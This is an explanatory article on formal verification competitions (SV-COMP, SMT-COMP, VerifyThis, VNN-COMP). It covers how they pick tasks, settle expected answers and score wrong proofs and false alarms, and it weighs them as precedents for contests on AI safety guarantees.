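# Formal methods competitions (SV-COMP, SMT-COMP, VerifyThis, VNN-COMP) as precedents for contests on AI safety guarantees

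## What are these competitions, and what do their tools claim to prove?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, circuit or other precisely described object behaves as intended. Researchers write tools that search for such proofs automatically or help a person construct them. Since the early 2000s they have also compared these tools in public competitions, where the organisers typically collect a set of problems, run every entry under the same limits on time and memory, and publish the results. SMT-COMP compares solvers for logical formulas, SV-COMP compares tools that analyse software, and VNN-COMP compares tools that analyse neural networks. At VerifyThis, people compete to prove programs correct within a time limit. All four competitions concern guarantees, meaning statements about everything a system could do within stated bounds, which makes them a possible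 precedent for contests on the safety of AI systems.

### A proof about every input

Here is a fragment of a C program that reads a whole number and is supposed to make it positive:

```c
int x = read_number();
if (x < 0)
    x = -x;
```

On most computers, an `int` takes up 32 bits and can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The smallest value has no positive counterpart, so if somebody enters it, the result of `-x` does not fit into 32 bits. This is called an overflow, and the C standard does not define what the program does next.

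A tester who tries 5, 0, −5 and −1,000 will see nothing wrong. A million random inputs would have about one chance in 4,300 of including the bad one. Unlike testing, a proof has to cover the inputs nobody tried as well.

A proof needs a *specification*, also called a property, which states exactly what the program must satisfy. SV-COMP has a property that fits this case, "no overflow", which Beyer and Strejček (2026) describe in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* as requiring that operations on signed integers never overflow. A program and a property form a *task*, and a tool's answer is its *verdict*: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. For the fragment above, the right verdict is "violated", and the input −2,147,483,648 is a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which the property fails. Anyone can confirm the counterexample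 by running the program once with that input.

If the programmer changes the second line to `if (x < 0 && x != INT_MIN)`, where `INT_MIN` is C's name for the smallest value, the property holds. Whenever the program reaches the third line, x lies between −2,147,483,647 and −1, so −x lies between 1 and 2,147,483,647, and all of those numbers fit. This argument covers about two billion inputs. A computer could also check this fragment by trying every input, but that quickly becomes impractical for larger programs. A program that reads two such numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

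The repaired program is still wrong, because if the user enters the smallest value, the result stays negative. But it satisfies "no overflow", because that property does not require a positive result, and a proof covers only the properties in the specification.

A verifier gives a *wrong proof* if it declares the original fragment free of overflow, and a *false alarm* if it declares the repaired fragment faulty. The slides for *SV-COMP 2025* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) label these outcomes "missed bug (unsound analysis)" and "false alarm (imprecise analysis)". For example, a verifier that tracks only whether x is negative, zero or positive cannot tell −5 from −2,147,483,648, so it cannot rule out an overflow at the third line of the repaired program. If it reports a violation on that basis, it raises a false alarm; a more careful design would return "unknown".

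A verifier is *sound* if it never declares that a property holds when the property is violated, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always settles the question. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. But Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can correctly settle every such question about every program, so makers of software verifiers must decide which cases their tools will leave unsettled.

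### Three kinds of tool

A software verifier takes a program's source code and a property, and returns one of three verdicts: "holds", "violated" or "unknown". With either of the first two, it also produces a witness, a file that lets other programs check the verdict. SV-COMP 2026 used six properties for C programs. They were the absence of overflow, memory safety, the release of all memory before the program ends, the absence of data races (clashes between threads that use the same memory without coordination), termination, and the requirement that execution never reach a given function, which can be used to mark any point in the code that must be unreachable. In the 2025 edition, each run was limited to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory, and a tool that ran out of either got the same score as for "unknown".

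An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks whether any values of its variables make a logical formula true. In plain satisfiability, or SAT, variables can only be true or false. The "theories" add other types, such as integers, real numbers, arrays and fixed-width machine words. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, list the possible answers as sat, unsat and unknown. "Sat" means that suitable values exist, and "unsat" means that none do.

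Software verifiers often call SMT solvers, because many questions about a program translate into questions about a formula. For the original fragment, with x ranging over the 32-bit integers, the verifier can ask whether

x < 0 and −x > 2,147,483,647

has a solution. The solver returns "sat" with x = −2,147,483,648, and the verifier has its counterexample. For the repaired fragment the verifier adds the condition x ≠ −2,147,483,648, the solver returns "unsat", and no input can cause the overflow. The formula describes the failure, so the absence of a solution is the good outcome.

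Programs with loops are harder, since a loop may run any number of times and one formula of this kind covers only one path through the code. For these programs, the verifier sends the solver a long series of queries and tries to generalise from the answers. Some solvers also return interpolants, which are intermediate formulas that show why a particular path cannot end in a violation and may rule out many other paths too. *SMTInterpol* (Hoenicke, 2026), a description of the solver of that name, reports that Ultimate Automizer and CPAchecker, the verifiers that won SV-COMP between 2016 and 2025, both used the solver. If a solver wrongly returns "unsat", the verifier that relied on it may issue a wrong proof.

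A neural network verifier takes in a trained network, a property and a time limit. The network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. The property sets bounds on the inputs and describes the outputs that must not occur, and here too "unsat" means that the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's problem sets. One long-running set consists of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs for the state of the aircraft and five outputs, one per advisory. Many other tasks concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one given input do not change the classification. For a photograph, the verifier might have to determine whether shifting each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range can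 change the label.

The usual method resembles the range argument for the C program. The verifier passes the permitted input range through the network layer by layer and computes bounds on the possible outputs. If the bounds exclude the forbidden outputs, the property holds. If they are too loose to settle whether it holds, a more advanced tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

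Two 2026 entries show what soundness and completeness mean in practice. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, looks for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property using bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither works. It does no splitting, so it is incomplete. SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. It may report that a property holds if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Das describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", which is fair because the method is a thorough form of testing, and an unsampled input could still violate the property.

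### The four contests

Much of this is modelled on the SAT Competition, a contest for solvers of true-or-false formulas that has run since 2002 and is older than any of the four. In its main track, a solver must back an "unsatisfiable" answer with a proof that another program can check. Ladner and colleagues still describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. The SAT Competition is still running, and in July 2026 it gave Armin Biere an award in Lisbon for open-source solvers whose code underlies many of its winners, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026).

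| Contest | First held | Usual host | Contestants | What they prove things about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-COMP | 2005 | SMT Workshop | SMT solvers | Logical formulas |
| VerifyThis | 2011 | ETAPS, a group of European software conferences | Human teams | Small, intricate programs |
| SV-COMP | 2012 | TACAS, one of the ETAPS conferences | Software verifiers | C and Java programs |
| VNN-COMP | 2020 | Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) | Neural network verifiers | Trained networks |

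SMT-COMP reached its 21st edition in 2026, not counting 2013, when the organisers ran an evaluation instead of a competition. Winterer and colleagues say its purpose is to spur advances in solvers on formulas of practical interest. They cite the SAT Competition and CASC, a contest for theorem provers, as evidence that public competitions do this. SMT Workshop's *Program* lists the presentation of the 2026 competition for 25 July, the workshop's final afternoon.

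SMT-COMP has five tracks, each split into divisions for different kinds of formula, and no single champion. The 2025 results varied widely between divisions. SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) covers equalities without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), and there Yices2 solved all 3,821 formulas and OpenSMT solved all but one. SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) allows quantifiers, which no algorithm can handle in every case, and the winner, cvc5, solved 1,714 of 4,426 formulas within the limit of 20 minutes each. SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality_LinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025) adds linear arithmetic to the quantifier-free equalities, and there SMTInterpol solved 1,798 of 1,936 formulas to cvc5's 1,795. A solver that leads in one division may trail in another, and a count of solved formulas means little without knowing which formulas they were.

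VerifyThis differs from the other three contests. Its organisers give teams a programming problem on the spot, each team chooses its verification tool, and a jury reads the resulting proofs. Contestants have to write much of the specification themselves, whereas in the other contests the organisers or the people who proposed the problems have already written it.

SV-COMP is the largest of the four competitions. Ten verifiers took part in 2012 and 62 in 2025, although 27 of the 62 had no team competing with them, and many of those were tools from earlier years. In 2026 the organisers evaluated 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs and 11 verifiers on 1,731 tasks with Java programs. Ultimate Automizer won the overall ranking for C, according to its developers' *Awards* page. The SV-COMP (2026) results page lists CPAchecker first on tasks about reaching a forbidden function and Symbiotic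 first in memory safety.

Beyer and Strejček list seven aims for the competition:

- to give an overview of the state of the art and make new verifiers more visible;
- to build a public repository of tasks that anyone may use as a benchmark;
- to set standards, such as a common language for properties, that make tools comparable;
- to speed the passage of new techniques into industry by showing which tools are strong at what;
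- to teach doctoral students and others how to run reproducible experiments;
- to give teams without large computers results on large benchmark sets;
- to preserve the tools themselves for later use.

The sixth aim is more ambitious than it sounds, since the verification runs of the 2025 edition alone used 2,312 days of processor time. The list does not include certifying software. A medal at SV-COMP is evidence about a verifier's performance on a published set of tasks, and the winning tool may or may not be able to determine whether a particular program in a car or a bank is free of faults.

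VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and held its first competition in 2020, according to its *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* page. Ladner and colleagues say it aims to compare existing methods objectively, bring together the researchers who work on them and help shape the direction of the field. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) offers entrants the chance to publish short papers about their tools, modelled on SV-COMP's. Entrants submit their tools before the conference and need not attend.

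Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. In the regular track, the best tool on each of 24 problem sets earned 100 points and the others earned a proportional share, so the maximum score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN, from a group led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, came first with 2,344.0 points. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks, finding that the property held in 1,982 and producing a counterexample in the other 1,182. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,813.6 points.

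A newcomer called Vibecheck nearly won, finishing between them with 2,278.6 points. Its makers are Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, and Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote much of the code and ran mostly on the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines techniques that other verifiers already used with a case-splitting solver that its makers think may be new.

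The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck or PyRAT, one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. Agate, an unfinished tool by David Shriver, had 955 and ended with a score of zero. The count includes missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, and Shriver blames Agate's performance partly on a late bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because on most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a wrong proof is counted only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

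## Where do the problems come from, and who decides the right answers?

In each of the automated contests, someone has to choose the tasks and decide which answers count as right. SV-COMP keeps a public collection in which every task has an expected verdict. SMT-COMP draws a random sample from a library of formulas, some of which have no recorded answer. At VNN-COMP, the competing teams propose many of the tasks and vote on which ones to include in the main ranking, usually without knowing the answers.

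### SV-COMP: a public collection with expected verdicts

SV-COMP tasks come from SV-Benchmarks, a public repository that anyone may add to. Each contribution includes a program, a property and an expected verdict. Beyer and Strejček explain in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that the licence must let others read, change, redistribute and run the program. It must also permit commercial use, so that makers of commercial verifiers can work with the tasks. The collection grew by about 3,000 C tasks and 400 Java tasks between the 2025 and 2026 editions.

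Some categories of C tasks exercise a single language feature, such as arrays, loops or recursion. Others contain real software, including Linux device drivers, the coreutils command-line programs and a C library from Amazon Web Services. The organisers want more industrial code, and Intel recently supplied some by publishing the source code of its TDX Module, which is security-critical firmware, and assigning resources to turn it into tasks. SV-COMP had 146 of these tasks in 2025 and 836 in 2026, when they made up about 2% of all C tasks. As part of this work, the organisers introduced a function to indicate that a verifier should assume nothing about the contents of a given block of memory. They plan to add more tasks that test whether verifiers handle this function correctly.

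Part of the growth in Java tasks came from ARG-V, a tool that fetches software projects from GitHub and prepares them for the competition. Each program still needs an expected verdict, and determining that is probably harder than fetching the program.

Before the final evaluation, the contest has a training phase in which teams may submit new versions of their tools repeatedly, and the organisers run them and show everyone the results. A team whose tool disagrees with an expected verdict can investigate and either repair the tool or report the task. In 2026 this phase took 7.5 million verification runs and 53 years of processor time, compared with 1.07 million runs and 9 years for one complete run of the final evaluation. Contestants therefore see the tasks, the expected verdicts and their own results in advance, which lets them tune their tools to the collection, but it also means that dozens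 of verifiers test the expected verdicts before the scores count.

About two weeks before the training phase ends, the organisers freeze the tasks. In the evaluation phase they run the tools again, and the teams inspect the results and may challenge tasks they consider faulty. If a task changes after the freeze, it becomes void and doesn't count for any team. (Until 2024, void tasks still counted towards the size of a category when the organisers normalised the scores.) A team therefore cannot win points by getting an expected verdict reversed at this stage. But it can avoid losing points on a task where its tool's answer contradicted the expected verdict, so it still has a reason to challenge those tasks and not others.

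A jury of the two chairs and representatives of the registered tools helps to resolve disputes. The four committee members in charge of task quality also each represent a verifier or validator. So the people who settle the right answers have tools in the competition. This is hard to avoid, since few people outside the teams are likely to know enough about both the programs and the rules. Rival teams at least have a reason to watch each other.

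### What if nobody agrees on what the program means?

An expected verdict assumes that everyone interprets the program the same way, and C makes this difficult. For example, the C standard does not specify which function runs first in `f() + g()`. If both functions change the same variable, a property may hold in one order and fail in the other, so a verifier that considers only one order may disagree with one that considers both. Beyer and Strejček write that a clear formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each program does) is "painfully missing for languages like C and Java".

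SV-LIB is an attempt to fix this. Dirk Beyer, Gidon Ernst, Martin Jonáš and Marian Lingsch-Rosenfeld designed the language in response to a proposal from a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025) describes it as an intermediate language that covers programs, properties and witnesses. A front end translates a program from C or another language into SV-LIB, and a back end then searches for a proof without having to support the original language.

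SV-COMP 2026 tried out SV-LIB in a demonstration category without medals. Beyer and Strejček give the number of tasks as 254 in their text and 261 in their results table. Three verifiers took part, and the best, SvLibChecker, scored 165 of 391 possible points. All three have ties to the language's designers. Lingsch-Rosenfeld represents SvLibChecker, Ernst represents PySvLib-CHC, and CPAchecker comes from LMU Munich, where Beyer works. It is too early to tell whether other groups will adopt the format.

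SV-LIB gives all verifiers a single translation of a C program to analyse. If two verifiers then disagree, at least one has a bug, and neither team can attribute the disagreement to its reading of the C standard. The ambiguity in C remains, because whoever writes the front end still has to decide how to translate `f() + g()`.

### SMT-COMP: a random sample from a library

SMT-COMP takes its formulas from SMT-LIB, a library independent of the competition. Solver users and developers submit formulas to it, and its maintainers sort them by logic, meaning the kinds of data and operations they contain. Within each logic, formulas from the same lowest-level folder of a submitter's files form a family, and they typically come from the same application or tool.

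The 2026 rules by Winterer and colleagues set out how the organisers get from this library to the tasks for the main track:

1. They may remove formulas that they consider inappropriate or uninteresting, and cut down families that would otherwise be over-represented. They prefer formulas that have some use outside SMT research.
2. They remove every formula that all solvers solved in less than one second in the 2018–2024 editions.
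3. They cap the number of formulas from each logic. If the library has n formulas in a logic and n is at most 300, all of them qualify. For larger logics, the cap is 300 formulas up to n = 600, then half of n up to n = 1,000, and 500 + (n − 1,000)/10 beyond that. A logic with 21,000 formulas would contribute 2,500.
4. They draw the sample at random. In logics with more than 600 formulas, they first pick one formula from each new family, so that new material always gets in.

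The organisers cannot steer the random choices towards a favoured solver, because the seed depends on numbers they do not control. Each team submits an integer with its solver, and the organisers add these together. To that sum they add the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index on a trading day set by the timetable, after multiplying the value by 100 and rounding it down. Anybody can repeat the draw with the published script.

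Before the solvers run, a program called the scrambler slightly alters each formula. For example, renaming x to y throughout changes a formula's text but not its answer. The scrambler also deletes all of the file's descriptive lines, including the one where SMT-LIB records the expected answer. These changes are meant to stop solvers from recognising a formula and returning a stored result, which the rules treat as cheating.

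Teams therefore know the library but not which formulas will be selected from it, whereas SV-COMP's teams know every task. The difference is small for logics with 300 formulas or fewer, because the competition uses nearly all of them. The 2026 edition used the previous year's release of SMT-LIB instead of the current one, to give all teams the same exposure to the formulas. The organisers also reduced the number of formulas, because the 2025 edition had taken 9.98 years of processor time and left little room for checking the results.

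SMT-COMP's organisers can remove a formula from the results if it turns out to be faulty, for instance because a syntax error affects some solvers and not others. Teams can ask for a removal, and organisers with a connection to a competing solver must stand aside. This rule matters in practice because two of the three organisers in 2026, Jonáš and Kolárik, belong to teams that develop solvers. SV-COMP, by contrast, gives competitors seats on its jury.

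### VNN-COMP: teams propose the problems and vote on them

VNN-COMP has no permanent library of this kind. Its organizers ask for proposals every year, although many problem sets are reused. In VNN-COMP, an instance is a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. In 2025, people proposed and discussed benchmarks on GitHub between April and June, and teams submitted their tools in mid-July.

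*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the proposers' descriptions of its benchmarks. Some benchmarks came from outsiders. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory contributed networks that predict settings for a power grid. But competitors supplied a large share. The winning team, α,β-CROWN, proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University. Stanley Bak, an organiser who also supervised the entry nnenum, was involved in three more.

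Whoever proposes a benchmark has considerable influence over what the competition measures. For a benchmark of image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that CROWN, the simplest of its own methods, could already verify. One competitor's method therefore determined which tasks counted as hard. This made the benchmark harder for everyone, and there is no evidence that it favoured the team's entry.

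The proposer also sets the time limits, which can total at most six hours across all instances of a benchmark. That allows six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The 45 collision-avoidance networks produce 186 instances, which originally took between seconds and days to verify, and some never finished. To fit them all in, the organisers gave each one 116 seconds, for a total of just under six hours. A benchmark on classifying sentences had 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each. In either benchmark, a tool that needs an hour to solve a difficult instance earns no points for it, however good its method is.

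Proposers have to submit their networks in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, and their properties in VNN-LIB, a format for bounds on inputs and outputs. In 2025 VNN-LIB could not express every property they wanted. Bak and Ali Arjomandbigdeli wanted to check that the output of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway stayed close to a simple linear function of its input. VNN-LIB did not support comparing outputs with inputs in this way, so they added connections to the network that pass the inputs through to the output, where the property could refer to them. The power-grid benchmark needed sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB also lacked, so its proposers built that part of the property into the network.

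These workarounds should leave the question unchanged if the proposers make no mistakes, but other adaptations change it. One proposal concerned a database index made of many small networks, where the first network selects which one answers. Verifiers could not easily handle the selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the same job. A proof about that larger network does not apply to the original index.

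A new version of the format, VNN-LIB 2.0, may help. Matthew Daggitt asked for comments on it in July 2025 and announced its release on 14 December, according to the archive of vnn-list, the field's mailing list.

Finally, the teams vote on the benchmarks. In 2025 a benchmark entered the regular track, which decides the main ranking, if at least half of the teams voted for it. A single vote was enough for the extended track, which has its own scores. Sixteen benchmarks entered the regular track and nine entered the extended one. The nine included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the largest network in the competition), two small vision transformers, an object detector and the power-grid networks.

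The vote limits the influence of any one proposer. For example, three of the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks ended up in the extended track. But the vote also lets contestants choose the benchmarks they are ranked on, and each team has a reason to vote for those its tool can handle. The main ranking may therefore understate how much trouble current verifiers have with less common kinds of network.

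### Four ways to know the right answer

The surest way to know the right answer is to build the problem around it. The RERS contest (Rigorous Examination of Reactive Systems), which Beyer and Strejček count among SV-COMP's closest relatives, does this for reactive systems, which are programs that keep responding to inputs. The organisers choose the properties first, then generate large, convoluted programs in which they already know which properties hold.

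VNN-COMP has a benchmark of this type called SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester. Manino generated 100 random true-or-false formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, and turned each into a neural network. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. If all inputs are exactly 0 or 1, then y₁ reaches 1 only when they make the formula true. Inputs such as 0.5 do not correspond to a truth value, and for these y₂ is positive. The verifier must determine whether

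y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0

can occur together. They can if and only if the formula is satisfiable, which Manino knew from the start.

SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains only properties that are violated. For some of them, the team hid counterexamples where the standard search methods are unlikely to find them. A verifier that reports "holds" on any instance probably has a bug.

Because constructed tasks are artificial, a tool's record on them may not carry over to networks that people want to use. An error in the generator could also produce a whole family of wrong answers.

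For real programs, someone has to label each task "violated" or "holds". A single failing execution proves a "violated" label, but a "holds" label may be backed by a proof or may only mean that nobody has found a violation yet. *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (2022) compared six verification algorithms on 6,024 tasks from SV-COMP 2022. Of these, 1,793 contained a known violation, and the other 4,231 were "assumed to be correct". Of the six algorithms, k-induction proved the most of those 4,231 tasks correct, with 2,158, or about half. Other tools may well have proved some of the rest.

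*Technical Report* (2026), on the formal semantics of a method for verifying Java programs, calls it circular that the community relies on tools to reveal bugs in the tasks while relying on correct labels to reveal bugs in the tools. Tasks often enter SV-COMP with provisional verdicts, which people revise when a tool finds a previously unnoticed bug.

Suppose a program labelled "holds" has such a bug. The first verifier to find it appears to have raised a false alarm, while verifiers that missed it appear to be right. That verifier's team must then show that the violation is real, for example by running the program on the failing input. If the team does this during the training phase, the organisers can correct the label before the freeze. If it does so later, the task becomes void. If every verifier misses the bug, the wrong label survives, and every verifier that answered "holds" earns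 points for a wrong proof.

Even with correct labels, a competition can miss a faulty tool. Java-Ranger, a verifier for Java, won gold medals in 2020, 2021 and 2025. *Technical Report* describes a bug, present since 2020, that could make Java-Ranger process statements in the wrong order and produce incorrect results. Work on the formal semantics revealed the bug only after the third medal.

When a problem has no known answer, a contest can compare the tools' answers with one another, as SMT-COMP does for formulas whose status is unknown. Any answer of "sat" or "unsat" counts as correct, unless two solvers that have made no errors on the formulas with known answers contradict each other. The organisers then remove the formula from the results and report the disagreement. They don't have to guess which solver is right, but the correct solver loses its point and the wrong one gets no further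 penalty. The method also works worst on the hardest formulas, because there may be only one solver's answer and no other to check it against.

A disagreement between solvers can be more useful if someone investigates it. CHC-COMP is a related contest for solvers of constrained Horn clauses, a type of formula that can represent programs with loops. Its *Competition Report* (2021) describes how, that year, the solver Golem answered "unsat" to a formula for which Spacer and Eldarica answered "sat". Golem's author confirmed a bug in the part of the solver that speeds up reasoning about loops, and supplied a version with that part switched off. This version answered "sat" to 179 formulas, down from 185. Because the author had found the cause, the organisers did not have to rely on the two-to-one majority. SV-COMP does decide many of its witnesses by a majority vote of the validators.

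Most VNN-COMP tasks have no labels, so the competition depends on counterexamples to expose wrong proofs, though rounding errors can make a counterexample valid on one machine and invalid on another. The choice of tasks therefore affects how likely a wrong proof is to be detected. For its image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help detect unsound verifiers. For its vision transformers, the team removed most such instances, and it warns that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

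The 2025 competition does not seem to have used the known answers for SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues say they will explore treating known answers as the ground truth in future, which implies that both benchmarks went through the same procedure as the others. Under that procedure, a tool that wrongly claimed that a SoundnessBench property held would have been penalised only if another tool found the counterexample that the benchmark's designers had hidden.

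## What does a wrong answer cost?

Organisers have to decide how much a wrong answer should count against a tool. The scoring rules need to discourage tools from always returning "unknown", which avoids every mistake, and from always guessing, which gives an answer to every task. SV-COMP and VNN-COMP deduct points for wrong answers, while SMT-COMP compares solvers first by their errors and then by how much they have solved.

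### Points, penalties and the break-even

In SV-COMP, a verifier gets 2 points for correctly reporting that a property holds and 1 point for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. It gets no points for answering "unknown", or for a correct answer if no other program confirms the required witness. Beyer and Strejček date these values to the 2021 edition.

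VNN-COMP does not distinguish between the two kinds of answer. Under the 2025 rules by Kaulen and colleagues, a correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Kaulen and colleagues note that the penalty has gone up since 2022 but don't explain why. Earlier editions also gave a bonus for speed, but the organisers dropped it in 2025, so a tool that took the whole time limit scored as much as one that answered at once. This probably helps tools a little if they take time to double-check their results.

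How sure should a tool be before it answers? Suppose a correct answer earns r points and a wrong one costs k times as much. If the tool is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p × r − (1 − p) × k × r

points, and "unknown" earns zero. Answering therefore pays if p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Answer | Correct | Wrong | k | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP, "holds" | +2 | −32 | 16 | 94.1% |
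| SV-COMP, "violated" | +1 | −16 | 16 | 94.1% |
| VNN-COMP 2025, either answer | +10 | −150 | 15 | 93.75% |

SV-COMP penalizes a wrong proof twice as heavily as a false alarm, but it also awards twice as many points for a correct proof as for a correctly reported violation, so a verifier needs the same confidence for either answer. If p is the probability that the property holds, a verifier maximizes its expected score by answering "holds" when p is above 16/17, "violated" when p is below 1/17, and "unknown" in between.

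Even large increases in the penalty raise the confidence threshold only slightly. Doubling VNN-COMP's penalty to 300 points would raise it from 93.75% to 96.8%. A threshold of 99% would require a penalty 99 times the reward, and 99.9% would require one 999 times the reward.

Most verifiers do not attach a probability to their verdicts, so this calculation applies more to their developers than to the tools. A team has to decide whether to submit an optimisation it has barely tested, or whether to switch on a shortcut that is usually right. Some entries openly accept a risk of being wrong. SobolBox reports that a property holds if a thorough search finds no violations. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, included a method based on conformal prediction alongside its conventional ones in 2025. Conformal prediction uses a sample of a network's outputs to compute a range that will contain a new output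 with a chosen probability. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such a guarantee normally concerns a randomly drawn input, whereas the penalty depends on whether any violating input exists, so the team cannot work out its risk of a penalty from even a high probability.

### When guessing pays

A verifier could guess an answer without analysing the program, based on the proportion of tasks in which the property holds. Across all C tasks in SV-COMP 2026 this proportion was 67%, far below the break-even point, so a tool that always answered "holds" would have lost many points. But in some categories the proportion is much higher.

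In one SV-COMP category, verifiers check whether multithreaded programs are free of overflows. According to the SV-COMP results page, the property holds in 660 of the category's 668 tasks, or 98.8%. SV-COMP doesn't yet require a confirmed witness for "holds" verdicts in this category, because few validators can check witnesses for such programs. A program that printed "holds" every time would have earned 660 × 2 − 8 × 32 = 1,064 points out of a possible 1,328. Only iekke, with 1,158, and Deagle, with 1,150, scored higher. UAutomizer (Ultimate Automizer), the overall champion, scored 865.

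Such an entry probably wouldn't survive long, since every tool is public and the jury reviews a paper about each one. Still, the example shows that a penalty of 16 times the reward is too small when about 99% of the answers are the same.

SV-COMP has a remedy for this but applies it only to validators, the programs that check other tools' witnesses. A validator earns and loses the same four amounts as a verifier. It loses 32 points if it confirms a faulty witness for a "holds" verdict or rejects a good witness for a violation, both of which in effect clear a faulty program.

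Most witnesses are good, so a validator that confirmed everything might do well. If 1% of the witnesses for "holds" verdicts were faulty, it would average 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 32 = 1.66 points per witness. To prevent this, the organisers average the scores for good and faulty witnesses separately and give the two averages equal weight. A validator that confirms everything then averages (2 − 32)/2 = −15 points per witness. If they scored verifiers this way too, a tool that always answered "holds" would get the same −15 per task in any category with at least one violation.

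VNN-COMP has a different weakness, because it penalises a wrong proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Suppose a tool's "holds" verdict is wrong with probability q, and that if it is wrong, somebody finds a counterexample with probability d. The tool loses 150 points with probability q × d and otherwise earns 10, so its average is

10 − 160 × q × d

and answering pays as long as q × d is below 1/16. If rivals find every counterexample (d = 1), this is the familiar 93.75%. If they find half of them, the tool needs only 87.5% confidence, and if they find one in ten, it needs 37.5%. Once d falls below 1/16, answering "holds" pays even if the tool is certain to be wrong.

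The penalty is therefore weakest where violations are hardest to find, which is also where a proof would be most valuable. SoundnessBench is an extreme case because its counterexamples are deliberately hidden. The penalty for falsely claiming a violation is not weakened in this way, because the tool must supply a counterexample and the organisers run the network on it.

VNN-COMP then converts the points for each benchmark into a score out of 100, so a wrong answer lowers a tool's score more on a small benchmark than on a large one. If the best tool solves every instance, a wrong answer takes 15 points off another tool's score on SAT ReLU, which has 100 instances, but only 1.4 points on the sentence-classification benchmark, which has 1,080.

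The 2025 rules contain no lower limit on scores. But in 2026 Agate finished with exactly zero despite 955 incorrect results, which at 150 points each carry a penalty of 143,250 raw points, so the organisers probably don't let scores fall below zero. If they apply this floor to each benchmark separately, a tool that cannot solve anything in a benchmark can guess on all of it without lowering its total score.

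### SMT-COMP counts errors first

SMT-COMP has no exchange rate between right and wrong answers within a division. Winterer and colleagues define the ranking as a series of comparisons:

1. The solver with fewer errors is ahead.
2. If they have the same number of errors, the solver with more correct answers is ahead.
3. If they are still level, the organisers compare elapsed time and then processor time.

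In 2025, SMTInterpol led cvc5 by three formulas in the division for linear arithmetic. If SMTInterpol had returned "sat" once where the recorded answer was "unsat", and cvc5 had made no errors, cvc5 would have won. SMTInterpol would also have ranked below every other solver without an error, including one that had solved a single formula, no matter how many more correct answers it gave.

When a solver makes an error, the organisers call it unsound for that division only, still publish its results, and let it compete normally in the others. They exclude it from the "largest contribution" ranking, which measures how many fewer formulas a division's solvers would collectively solve without a given solver. They also stop using it to check some of the other solvers' results in that division. If only one or two sound solvers remain, the organisers remove the whole division from the largest-contribution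 ranking, so one solver's error can prevent its rivals from winning an award.

SMT-COMP counts a "sat" or "unsat" as an answer even if the solver crashes immediately afterwards, and the organisers warn teams not to print either word by accident, for instance in an error message. In one track, a solver must answer a sequence of related queries like those a software verifier might send, and if it gets one wrong, it loses the credit for all the correct answers in the sequence.

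All of this applies only when the library records the correct answer. If two solvers disagree about a formula of unknown status and one of them already has a recorded error, the formula stays in the results and both solvers get credit for their contradictory answers. The credit barely helps the solver with the error, since it still ranks behind solvers without errors.

Besides the division rankings, there is a competition-wide ranking that uses points. Such a ranking existed from 2014 to 2018. The organisers dropped it in 2019 because it favoured solvers that entered many divisions, and brought back an overall ranking in 2025. Under the 2026 rules, a solver that makes no errors in a division of N formulas and solves n of them earns

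(n/N)² × log₁₀ N

and a solver with any errors gets −2 × log₁₀ N. Since the penalty is fixed, one error costs as much as 500.

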